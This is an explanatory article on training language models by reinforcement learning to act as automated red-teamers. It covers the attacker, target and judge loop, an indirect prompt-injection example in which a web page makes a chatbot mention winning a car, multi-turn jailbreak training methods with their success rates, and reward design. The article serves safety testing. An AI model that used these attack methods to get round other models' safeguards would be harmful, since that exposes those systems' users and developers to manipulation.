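# Reinforcement learning as an automated red-teamer: rewarding severe failures and keeping the search exploratory

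## What a trained red-teamer is

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find and report its weaknesses. The term dates from the early 1960s in the United States, when a "red" team played the Soviet side in military simulations. Computer security specialists later adopted it, followed by AI developers. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the practice for AI in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a system, often together with its developers. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, lists harmful or discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behavior as examples of such flaws.

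An attack on a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is usually a piece of text. Many people still write attacks by hand, but a second language model can write them too. A trained red-teamer is a second model that has been trained to write attacks by reinforcement learning. In this training, each attack receives a score based on how the attacked model responds, and the red-teamer changes so that high-scoring attacks become more likely. Laboratories now use such attackers on their own products. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5.6 against attacks from a model described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026).

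### Attacker, target and judge

The training has three main parts. The attacker is the model that learns to write attacks. The target is the model under test. The judge scores the target's reply.

A harmless goal is enough to show how they fit together. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained an attacker at OpenAI on goals that were mostly just irrelevant to what the user had asked. One of their sample goals is to make a chatbot mention winning a car. A round of training on that goal runs roughly as follows:

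1. The attacker receives the goal, along with a plain example of an attack, and writes its own version.
2. The training software puts that text into a web page, which the target reads while answering a user's question about something else.
3. The target replies to the user.
4. The judge, itself a language model, receives the reply and a yes-or-no question: does this text mention winning a car? The probability it assigns to "yes" becomes the score.
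5. The training algorithm adjusts the attacker so that texts with high scores become more likely, and the next round begins.

Security researchers call the attack in step 2 an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction reaches the target through material it reads on the user's behalf. A stray remark about a car does no damage, but it is still a failure because the target followed an instruction that came from a web page and not from the user. The same weakness could let a stranger's text steer the target toward something worse.

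A language model can also write the goals that the loop needs. Beutel and colleagues asked one for hundreds of goals at a time, each with a matching criterion for the judge, and ended up with 4,664 training examples for this task. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a loop in which the judge can be a fixed rule or a small classifier instead of a language model. That is enough for some goals, such as finding cases where a product refuses too much, because a program only has to check whether the product refused.

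For any goal, the attacker assigns a probability to every text it might write. This probability distribution is its *policy*, which training changes. The *reward* is the number the attacker is trained to increase. It starts from the judge's score, but designers usually include other terms. Beutel and colleagues multiplied the score by several terms, including one that lowers the reward for long attacks. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, used three reward levels: low for output too garbled to contain an attack, slightly higher for a well-formed attack that fails, and high for an attack that works.

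Neither scheme measures *severity*, meaning how bad a failure is. In the car example, the score is the judge's confidence that the reply mentions a car. A reply that answers the user's question and then adds a line about the car could score the same as one that ignores the question, although the second is clearly worse. Severity is also distinct from frequency, since a target may fail badly once in a million conversations or trivially in every tenth.

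### The original aim, and four ways of pursuing it

The approach goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Perez, Huang and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind. They wanted test cases that were natural, varied and likely to elicit harmful replies. Natural text matters because users may run into the same failures, whereas earlier automatic methods often produced gibberish. Variety helps catch different kinds of failure. The method also had to work without access to the target's internals, so the attacker writes a text, the target replies, and a classifier picks out the harmful replies.

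Perez and colleagues targeted a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and also used Gopher as the attacker. The attacks were questions that might open a conversation. A smaller version of Gopher acted as the judge, estimating the probability that a reply was offensive. The researchers compared four ways of producing the questions, which differ mainly in how they use the judge's score.

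*Zero-shot sampling* uses the judge only at the end. The attacker receives a one-line prompt for a list of questions to ask someone and generates half a million continuations. The judge then sorts the replies to those questions. Only 3.7% of the replies were offensive, but that came to 18,444 failures, found without any handwritten test cases.

*Few-shot sampling* puts some of those questions back into the prompt as examples for the attacker to imitate. It favors questions that scored high and changes the examples each time to keep the output varied. The attacker's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, do not change.

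*Supervised fine-tuning* does change the attacker's weights. The attacker trains on the zero-shot questions that succeeded and learns to write more questions like them. Perez and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data, partly to preserve variety.

*Reinforcement learning* trains the fine-tuned model further by having it try new questions and learn from the score of each. To keep this attacker from settling on one high-scoring question, Perez and colleagues penalized it for moving away from its starting point (a KL penalty) and tested three penalty strengths.

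| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Overlap between questions (Self-BLEU) | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot sampling | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot sampling | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, middle penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
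| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Self-BLEU measures how much wording a question shares with the others in its set, so a high number means repetitive questions. In the first six rows, every gain in success comes with a loss of variety, but the amount lost for each gain varies widely. Few-shot sampling doubles the success rate of zero-shot sampling with very little loss of variety. Supervised fine-tuning loses more variety for one extra percentage point of success, which may not mean much because the judge agreed with human labels only 84.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty comes close to the human adversaries in both success and variety. With a weaker penalty, success triples, but the attacker largely repeats itself, using one word in 78% of its questions.

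Zero-shot sampling generates questions without regard to the target's weaknesses, so if half a million of them draw no harmful reply, that is some evidence that the target is safe on questions of that kind. The success rate of an attacker trained with reinforcement learning does not provide the same evidence, because it depends on the attacker's skill as much as on the target's weakness.

Gopher and the training algorithm in that experiment are long out of date, but the trade-off has lasted. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft used newer models and a newer algorithm, and their attackers' output still narrowed during training.

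### How it differs from other kinds of testing

Human testers bring knowledge of what real users and real adversaries do, and they notice failures that nobody thought to write a judge for. They are also slow and expensive, which limits how many cases they can produce. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts on 30 hacking challenges hosted by their company, Dreadnode. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the challenges they took on, against 47.6% for users who typed everything by hand. On some of the more creative challenges, though, the successful manual users were about five times faster. The comparison is limited because "automated" here mostly means scripts, not trained attacker models, and because people who write scripts may be better at these challenges anyway.

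Humans and models also find different things. In the Gopher experiment, Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that most often coincided with an offensive verdict, and 37 of them did not appear in the human adversaries' dataset. The human adversaries asked openly offensive questions far more often than the attacker did. Perez and colleagues presented their method as a complement to manual testing, and no later work has given a reason to revise that view.

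A fixed test set, or benchmark, takes few resources to run and tests every model on the same questions, but developers train against it, directly or indirectly. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that scores then approach the maximum while unresolved problems shift to areas the benchmark doesn't cover, which can create a false sense of security. An attacker that learns from the target's replies can shift its search to those areas. Red teaming more broadly has the same aim. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's work, describes it as going beyond benchmarks by imitating real attacks on whole products.

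The method most similar to a trained attacker is automated search that changes no weights. Some search methods mutate and recombine prompts, as a genetic algorithm does. Others adjust the end of a prompt until the target complies, or have an ordinary language model repeatedly revise a failed attack. These methods also adapt to the target. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), a survey, places prompted and trained attackers in one framework, in which an evaluator's signal returns to the attacker and shapes the next attempt. A search uses that signal to change the next prompt or a stored list of attacks, whereas training uses it to update the attacker's weights, which carry over to the next goal. An attacker can do both. The one that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained also adapts to the target's replies during a conversation.

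### What training buys

The usual argument for training an attacker is that it saves compute. A search has to be run in full for every new goal. Training takes a lot of compute at the start, but each attack then takes little more than the compute needed to generate its text. If training takes *F* units of compute, each attack from the trained attacker takes *c*, and each attack by search takes *s*, then training uses less compute overall once the number of attacks exceeds *F* / (*s* − *c*).

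*Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) reports token counts for a trained attacker that combines text and images (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training took the equivalent of 6.34 billion tokens. Each test case then took 1.42 million tokens, compared with 2.13 million for a search method. At those rates, the trained attacker uses fewer tokens overall, including training, after around 8,900 cases. Over the study's 11,760 cases, it used a modest 8.1% fewer.

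A trained attacker does not always need less computation than a search method, even at run time. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes a search method that needs no training, reports about 0.6 seconds of processor time per attempt, compared with about 1.8 for a trained rival, or at least 4.7 with the rival's training included. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) estimates that training an attacker with reinforcement learning takes about 10,000 queries to the target, which can cost more than $100 for a model such as GPT-5. It adds that the resulting attackers often do poorly against other targets, so each new model may require training again. Each of these comparisons comes from the developers of one of the competing methods, so the exact ratios are somewhat suspect.

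The evidence is mixed on whether a trained red-teamer's skill carries over to new targets and goals. *Agent Against Agent* is pessimistic, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers also worked on targets absent from training. Padmakumar and colleagues found that training a small open model with 8 billion parameters on one set of goals improved its performance on goals it had not been trained on.

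Training also makes a model better at attacking, which may matter more than the price. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that capable models unhindered by safety training did not automatically attack well; they had to learn to exploit a target's weaknesses. On the prompt injection task from the car example, Beutel and colleagues' attacker succeeded in about 2% of attempts before training and about 32% after the simplest version of their reinforcement learning.

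### One failure or all of them

Suppose the chatbot in the car example has four weaknesses. It will mention the car if the web page makes the request in the name of the site's owner, in Welsh, in rhyme, or inside a table of prices. Each of these is a *strategy*, an approach that many different wordings can share. If the attacker finds the owner's name first, it gets the full reward every time it uses that strategy, and it earns nothing extra for discovering another. After enough training, it may write only requests in the owner's name, in a hundred slightly different wordings.

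This narrowing to a few attacks or strategies, when others would also succeed, is called *mode collapse*. In this example, the attack success rate (the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful) is 100%, but *coverage* (the share of the target's distinct failures that the search has found) is one in four. A developer who saw only the success rate would fix the problem with the owner's name and release a chatbot that still had the other three weaknesses.

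This worry extends beyond invented chatbots. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that an attacker that learns from a general safety classifier might elicit only profanity, even though the classifier can recognize many other kinds of harm. Variety alone doesn't solve the problem, because it is easy to produce varied attacks that don't work. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* says automated red-teamers tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that fail.

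Rewarding failures by severity makes the problem worse. A developer has good reason to reward the worst failures most, since those most need fixing before release. But a larger reward for one kind of failure also pulls the attacker more strongly toward it and away from any other flaws in the target. An attacker that learns to find the worst failure may therefore miss the others.

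## How policy-gradient training turns scores into attacks

The judge gives each attack a single score, and only after the attacker has written the whole text and the target has replied. Most trained red-teamers use *policy-gradient* algorithms to turn that score into changes to the attacker's weights. These algorithms estimate how a small change to each weight would affect the expected reward, then adjust the weights to raise it. REINFORCE is the basic version. A2C, PPO and GRPO build on it and differ mainly in what they compare each attack's reward with and how far they let one batch of attacks move the policy.

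### Writing as a series of choices

A language model writes one token at a time. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for red-teamers trained by reinforcement learning, describes this as a decision process. At step *t*, the *state* *s*ₜ is the goal plus everything the attacker has written so far, and the *action* *x*ₜ is the next token. The attacker gives every token in its vocabulary a probability π(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), picks one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text to form the next state.

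The probability of a whole attack *x* with *n* tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(*x*) = log π(*x*₁ | *s*₁) + log π(*x*₂ | *s*₂) + … + log π(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ)

To make an attack more likely, training therefore raises the probability of each of its tokens at the point where that token occurred. In the car example, a 60-token attack involves 60 choices but earns only one reward, which doesn't directly show which words got the chatbot to mention the car. Working out which choices led to the reward is called the *credit assignment* problem.

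### REINFORCE

Ronald Williams published REINFORCE in 1992. It maximizes the expected reward, which is the reward *R*(*x*) of every possible attack, weighted by the attack's probability:

*J* = Σₓ π(*x*) *R*(*x*)

If the target's replies vary, *R*(*x*) stands for the average reward of that text. Only π depends on the attacker's weights, so the gradient of *J* (the direction in which it rises fastest) is

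∇*J* = Σₓ *R*(*x*) ∇π(*x*)

Nobody can add this up over every possible text. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π(*x*) = ∇π(*x*) / π(*x*), and substituting that turns the sum into an average over the attacks that the attacker actually writes:

∇*J* = Σₓ π(*x*) *R*(*x*) ∇log π(*x*) = E[ *R*(*x*) ∇log π(*x*) ]

Here E means the expected value. A program can estimate it by sampling attacks, multiplying each attack's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results. The method uses only the reward's numerical value, so it works without access to the target's internals.

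These estimates are very noisy. For example, an attacker might have only two texts to choose from, A and B, and write each half the time. A earns 0.9 on average and B earns 0.7. A single weight sets the odds between them, and ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A sample of A gives an estimate of 0.9 × 0.5 = +0.45, and a sample of B gives 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.35. Their average, +0.05, is correct, since training should favor A slightly. But each estimate is far from that average, and whenever the attacker writes B, the update makes B more likely even though it is the worse attack.

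Subtracting a *baseline* *b* from the reward reduces this noise. With *b* = 0.8, A counts as +0.1 and B as −0.1. Both samples then give an estimate of +0.05, so the noise disappears in this example, though real baselines only reduce it. A baseline does not bias the estimate as long as *b* does not depend on which attack the attacker wrote. The probabilities of all attacks always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. On average, the baseline changes the estimate by a multiple of that sum, which is also 0. The difference *R*(*x*) − *b* is called the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes an attack more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

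### The base objective

Most systems also subtract a KL penalty, as the Gopher experiment did, which helps to keep the attacker from repeating itself or drifting into gibberish. The penalty grows as the attacker moves away from a fixed reference model, usually the attacker as it was before reinforcement learning:

*J* = E[ *R*(*x*) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this formula, π₀ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

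KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log π(*x*) − log π₀(*x*) ]

The penalty is zero when the trained attacker and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. Suppose the reference model would write a certain attack once in 10,000 attempts, and the trained attacker writes it once in ten. The attack has become 1,000 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. The penalty multiplies this logarithm by β, so it takes 0.69 off the attack's reward when β = 0.1 and 1.38 when β = 0.2. If the attack earns a reward of 1, the larger penalty outweighs the reward, and training pushes the attack's probability back down.

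Perez and colleagues wrote the same trade-off as a weighted average, with a weight of α on the KL penalty and 1 − α on the reinforcement-learning loss. They used α = 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4, which correspond to β of about 0.43, 0.54 and 0.67. This range is fairly narrow given how much the results differed.

### A2C: a learned baseline

A fixed baseline ignores the fact that some goals are harder than others. A2C, short for advantage actor-critic, learns its baseline instead. The *actor* is the attacker. The *critic* is a network that reads the text so far and predicts the final reward. In the simplest form, the advantage of each token is

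*A*ₜ = *R* − *V*(*s*ₜ)

where *V*(*s*ₜ) is the critic's prediction just before the attacker wrote that token. Training adjusts the attacker using these advantages and adjusts the critic to make its predictions more accurate.

The critic also helps a little with credit assignment. Suppose an attack on the car chatbot succeeds and earns 1. The critic predicted 0.2 until the attacker used a phrase invoking the site's owner, and 0.7 after that. The tokens up to and including that phrase have an advantage of 0.8, and the tokens after it have an advantage of 0.3, because success was already likely. The harmless words before the phrase still get as much credit as the phrase itself.

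Perez and colleagues trained their Gopher attacker with A2C. Their critic, a small network with two hidden layers, predicted the final reward at every token from the attacker's internal representation of the text. Because the critic reused the attacker's layers, they did not need a second model as large as Gopher. To save memory, they also froze the first 64 of the attacker's 80 layers.

The reward was −log(1 − *p*) rather than *p* itself, where *p* is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. If the attacker's text contained no question mark, the reward was a flat −3. Raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much reward as raising it from 0 to 0.9, so the formula strongly rewards making the judge more certain, even when the reply is no more offensive than before.

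### PPO: limiting each update

Every attack costs a call to the target and another to the judge, so it is wasteful to use a batch of attacks for one small update and then discard it. But after a few updates on the same batch, the attacker is no longer the policy that wrote those attacks, and the gradient estimates become unreliable. PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes some reuse possible by limiting how much each batch can change the policy. It compares the new probability of each token with the old one:

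ρₜ = π(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / π′(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

Here π′ is the policy that wrote the batch and π is the policy being updated. A ratio of 1.1 means that the token is now 10% more likely than when the attacker wrote it. For each token, PPO then maximizes

min( ρₜ *A*ₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ₜ )

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. If a token in a successful attack had a probability of 0.10, the objective improves as that probability rises to 0.12. Beyond 0.12, the clipped term is flat, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If the attack failed, the objective improves as the probability falls, until it reaches 0.08.

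Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction. If the probability of a token from a successful attack has fallen to 0.07, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so its gradient can still raise the probability. Even with clipping, the probability can rise past 0.12, because all tokens share the same weights and updates for other tokens also affect this one.

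PPO normally uses a critic to estimate the advantages. Zheng and colleagues' PPO code also adds a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random. It collects 256 attacks at a time, splits them into mini-batches of 16, and goes through them four times, making 64 updates per batch. Clipping has no effect on the first of these updates, when every ratio equals 1, and matters only because the algorithm keeps updating on the same batch.

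### GRPO: comparing attacks on the same goal

Researchers at DeepSeek introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization) in 2024 for training models on mathematics. It needs no critic. For each goal, the attacker writes a group of *G* attacks, and the group supplies the baseline. The advantage of attack *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ) / σ

where *R*ᵢ is its reward, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This suits red teaming well, because it is easy to make many attempts at the same goal. The full objective combines that advantage with PPO's clipping and the KL penalty:

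*J* = E[ (1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/*n*ᵢ) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ *A*ᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ᵢ ) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The inner sum runs over the *n*ᵢ tokens of attack *i*, and ρᵢₜ is the probability ratio of its token *t*. Every token in an attack has the same advantage. Implementations differ slightly. This version divides by *n*ᵢ, which gives each attack the same total weight, so a token in a long attack counts for less. Bullwinkel and colleagues divide by the total number of tokens in the batch, which gives each token the same weight and long attacks more influence.

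Suppose the attacker makes eight attempts to get the chatbot to mention the car, and two of them work. Those two each get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0.

1. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25.
2. Each success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. The average squared deviation is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.43.
3. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

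The eight advantages add up to zero, so if all eight attacks are equally long and open with the same greeting, the pushes on the greeting cancel out and its probability stays about the same. A phrase that occurs only in the two successful attacks becomes more likely, whether or not it contributed to their success. Training therefore needs many groups to separate phrases that help from phrases that appeared in successful attacks by chance.

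The size of the push depends on how common success is within the group:

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A success gets the largest advantage when it is the only one in its group, so GRPO reacts quickly to the first attack that works on a hard goal. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. If the two best attacks had scored only 0.1 and the others 0, their advantages would still be +1.73. GRPO can therefore reinforce a trivial failure on one goal as strongly as a disastrous failure on another. Differences in severity affect the advantages only within a group.

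### When every attack scores the same

If all eight attacks fail and score 0, or all eight succeed and score 1, every score equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in this case. The attacker then learns nothing from the group about what works, although the target and judge have processed all eight attempts. Such groups are common when successes are rare. With a critic, the attacker can still learn from such a group. If the critic predicted a reward of 0.3 and all eight attacks earned 0, each has an advantage of −0.3.

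Another solution is to add a second reward that usually differs between attacks even when all eight fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues had the judge also score the attacker's own text for coherence, for sticking to the goal and for following its instructions.

If the attack rewards in a group range from 0 to 1 and the text scores only from 0.4 to 0.5, the attack rewards dominate when the two are simply added. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GDPO, which standardizes each kind of reward separately within the group before adding them. They gave the attack reward a weight of 1 and the text score a weight of 0.5. After standardization, these weights control the balance between the rewards, whatever their original spread.

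### Credit across a conversation

Many failures appear only after several *turns*, each a message from the attacker and a reply from the target. This makes credit assignment harder, because an early message may matter a great deal or not at all, and the reply to it may look harmless either way. Much of the research on this concerns *jailbreaking*, or getting a model to comply with a request that its safety training should make it refuse.

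*SEMA* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) avoids most of the problem by having the attacker write all its messages in advance. The training software sends them to the target one by one, and the judge scores only the last reply. This plan is a single text with a single reward, so GRPO works without changes. The search space is also much smaller. With ten plausible messages and ten plausible replies at each turn, a five-turn conversation has 10 billion possible paths, but the attacker has only 100,000 possible plans.

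The drawback is that the attacker can't react to the target's replies. If the target refuses at the second turn, the third message is the same as it would have been otherwise. Long plans are also hard to write. Feng and colleagues tried limits of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 turns, and their attacker did best with 7. They suspect that their attacker, with 3 billion parameters, was too small to write good ten-turn plans. They also had to fine-tune their attackers on well-formed plans first. One model trained without this step kept refusing to write attacks, so it never learned any.

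Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, AdvGRPO, takes the opposite approach. The attacker sees each reply before writing its next message, and the judge scores every reply separately. Each turn becomes its own training example, so four conversations of up to three turns produce a group of up to twelve examples. A message that provokes a refusal gets almost no reward, even if the attacker succeeds later. This makes the feedback precise but undervalues a message that only sets up a later one. Grouping all turns together adds to the problem, because opening messages are compared with closing messages, which naturally score higher. The text score partly offsets this, because in conversations the judge rates the attacker's messages as a series, including how well they build on one another.

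Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the two methods using attackers built on the same 14-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4.1 as the target. On AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that supplied both methods' training goals, SEMA succeeded on 92.5% of goals and AdvGRPO on 90.0%. On HarmBench, which neither had trained on, AdvGRPO succeeded on 91.0% and SEMA on 84.5%. AdvGRPO also led on HarmBench against three other targets, by 9 to 11 percentage points. They suggest that an attacker that writes everything in advance overfits to plans that suit its training goals. That is plausible, but the two attackers also trained against different targets and with different rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the target's replies.

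He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much each turn contributes. In *Not All Turns Matter*, they removed one earlier turn at a time from finished conversations and had the target answer the final message again. In successful attacks, removing a turn made the new reply safe 47.1% of the time. The other 52.9% of turns were redundant by this test, yet standard GRPO would have rewarded them just as much. The split is approximate because a target that answers the same conversation differently each time will make some useless turns look critical, and two turns that can each replace the other will both look redundant.

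He and colleagues used this test during training to give more credit to turns whose removal made the final reply less harmful. They also divided the blame unevenly across turns in failed attacks and added a penalty for each refusal. Averaged over three targets and three sets of goals, plain GRPO succeeded 72.4% of the time. Redistributing the credit in successful attacks raised this to 77.5%, redistributing the blame raised it to 81.6%, and the refusal penalty raised it to 85.0%. The method requires extra replies from the target for every successful attack in training.

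Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, get by without those extra replies. Like Bullwinkel and colleagues, they have the judge score every reply, but they also credit a message for what happens later. The advantage of turn *t* in conversation *i* has two parts:

*A*ᵢₜ = *w*₁ *I*ᵢₜ + *w*₂ *F*ᵢₜ

*I*ᵢₜ is the score of the immediate reply, and *F*ᵢₜ is the total score of all later replies. The method standardizes both against scores from the same turn in other conversations about the same goal, so it compares opening messages, for example, only with other opening messages. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each counts. Scores from earlier turns are left out because a message can't have caused them.

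With three attempts per goal and up to five turns per attempt, two versions of this method succeeded on 98.3% and 97.9% of goals, compared with 86.6% for SEMA and 86.2% for a method from *TROJail* (2025), which adds hand-designed rewards for individual turns to a reward for the outcome. The comparison with SEMA somewhat favors the new method, because it counts a success at any turn, while SEMA trains its attacker to succeed at the last one. When Park and colleagues counted only the last turn and allowed one attempt, their method and SEMA performed about equally on the target used in training (71.4% and 71.1%). On other targets, their method still succeeded more often (57.2% versus 43.9%).

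### How much the implementation matters

The same algorithm can give different results under different settings. To compare methods fairly, Zheng and colleagues rebuilt five red-teaming methods on the same PPO code, varying only the novelty rewards and the handling of gibberish. One of the five is plain PPO, which they attribute to Perez and colleagues, although the original experiment used A2C. They gave each method 50,000 queries to the target and repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

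Collecting 256 attacks before each round of updates, with mini-batches of 16, gave better results than smaller batches in most experiments. A larger batch better represents what the attacker currently writes, so the gradient estimates are less noisy. Training with batches of 64 and mini-batches of 32 was so unstable that Zheng and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

Their conclusion about the KL penalty is less convincing. They call both the penalty and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) necessary, but in the experiment they highlight, removing the penalty alone barely changed the scores. Performance dropped sharply only when they also removed LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. LoRA probably already limits how far the attacker can move from its starting point, which makes a penalty with a weight of only 0.001 redundant.

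How the methods penalize gibberish also affected the results. Some of the five subtract a fixed penalty. Others set a limit on gibberish and, during training, raise the penalty when the average attack exceeds that limit and lower it otherwise. Zheng and colleagues report that the adjustable penalty works better, but the methods they compare also use different novelty rewards, which could account for some of the gap. With a badly chosen learning rate, the adjustable penalty oscillated and destabilized training until the researchers replaced its update rule with a steadier one.

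All these experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the attacker, with attacks of at most ten tokens. They are good evidence that such details can change a result, but weak evidence about which settings suit a modern attacker. The settings in published work vary widely:

| | Perez and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A2C | PPO | GRPO |
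| Attacker | Gopher, 280 billion parameters | GPT-2 | Qwen models, 7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Source of the baseline | Critic | Critic | Mean of the group |
| Batch or group size | 16 | 256, in mini-batches of 16 | Groups of 8 attacks or 4 conversations |
| Learning rate | 0.000002 | 0.00003 | 0.000005 |
| KL weight (β) | 0.43 to 0.67 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Weights trained | Last 16 of 80 layers | Last two blocks, or LoRA | LoRA |

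The KL weights in the table are not directly comparable because Perez and colleagues' reward has no upper limit, Zheng and colleagues add several rewards together, and Bullwinkel and colleagues standardize theirs. The same β can therefore be a strong restraint in one system and almost none in another, so a team that borrows a published value still has to tune it for its own reward.

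## What it means to reward severity

A policy-gradient algorithm trains a policy to increase whatever reward it receives. In red teaming, a judge usually assigns this reward, and researchers often call it the harmfulness of the target's reply. It could measure whether the target failed, how sure the judge is that it failed, how bad the failure was, or how likely real users are to cause it.

### Four quantities behind one score

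Suppose a pharmacy tests its chatbot with a judge that recognizes offensive language. The scores in this table are invented, but each case is easy to imagine:

| Reply | Did the chatbot fail? | Judge's score | How bad? | How common in real use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult, in reply to a string of gibberish | Yes | 0.99 | Mild | Almost never |
| A dose ten times too high, in reply to an ordinary question | Yes | 0.01 | Possibly fatal | Every week |
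| An accurate summary of a customer's complaint, with the swearing left in | No | 0.90 | Harmless | Every week |
| A polite hint that people of one nationality tend to steal | Yes | 0.55 | Serious | Rarely |

An attacker trained with this judge would learn to draw out insults and quoted swearing, and would probably never find the overdose. A more accurate judge would help but still wouldn't measure severity. Even a perfect classifier of failures would give both the insult and the overdose a score of 1, because both are certainly failures.

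Turning the judge's confidence into a yes or no also requires a threshold. Perez and colleagues point out that lowering the threshold catches more real failures but also produces more false alarms.

Published work often conflates confidence with severity. Perez and colleagues describe their aim as maximizing expected harmfulness, but they average a classifier's probability. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) defines the effectiveness of an attack in the same way. Confidence and severity are correlated to some extent, since a blatant slur is both worse and easier to recognize than an ambiguous joke. But confidence is a much weaker guide to severity among replies that all score above 0.9.

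### What the logarithm rewards

That choice matters a lot under the Gopher experiment's reward, −log(1 − *r*), where *r* is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. Suppose attack X always gets a reply with *r* = 0.9, while attack Y gets one with *r* = 0.999 half the time and *r* = 0.1 the other half.

| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average of *r* | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Share of replies with *r* above 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
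| Average of −log(1 − *r*) | 2.30 | 3.51 |

X has the higher plain average and the higher success rate. Under the logarithm, Y scores 6.91 when it works and 0.11 when it doesn't, which averages 3.51, while X scores 2.30 every time. Training on this reward therefore favors Y, even though it fails half the time.

This happens because the slope of the function is 1/(1 − *r*). A small rise in *r* adds twice as much reward at 0.5 as at 0, ten times as much at 0.9, and a thousand times as much at 0.999. Because the curve bends upward, an attack with variable scores earns more than a steady attack with the same average score. Y earns as much as an attack that scores 0.97 every time.

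Classifier scores tend to bunch up near 1, where a plain average barely reflects the difference between 0.99 and 0.999. The logarithm spreads these scores out, which is useful if the classifier becomes more certain as replies become more harmful. But a classifier can be certain for other reasons, such as a swear word that appeared in thousands of its training examples. If a stock obscenity scores 0.999 and a cruel but politely worded remark scores 0.9, the obscenity gets three times the reward, even if the remark is more harmful.

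The logarithmic reward also adds little incentive to improve attacks that have only begun to work. For small *r*, −log(1 − *r*) is almost equal to *r*, so raising an attack's score from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the reward by about 0.04 with or without the logarithm.

Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, repeated the Gopher experiment with much smaller models and a reward of −3 log(1 − *r*). The factor of 3 does not change which attacks earn more, but it makes any fixed KL penalty relatively weaker. Their most successful attacker drew offensive replies with 68.9% of its questions, up from 42.1% before reinforcement learning, but 83% of its questions contained the same sexual word. Srivastava and colleagues note that such an attacker is no use for finding racial prejudice or gender bias. The logarithm does not fully explain this narrow focus, because the examples used for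 fine-tuning already leaned toward sexual content, but nothing in the reward encouraged the attacker to try less obvious kinds of offense.

### Yes or no, rubrics and several judges

The simplest alternative is a binary reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is easy to check, and it gives the attacker no reason to seek tiny increases in the judge's confidence once an attack has succeeded. But it gives the same reward for eliciting an insult as for eliciting advice that could lead to an overdose, and it gives no reward for an attack that almost worked.

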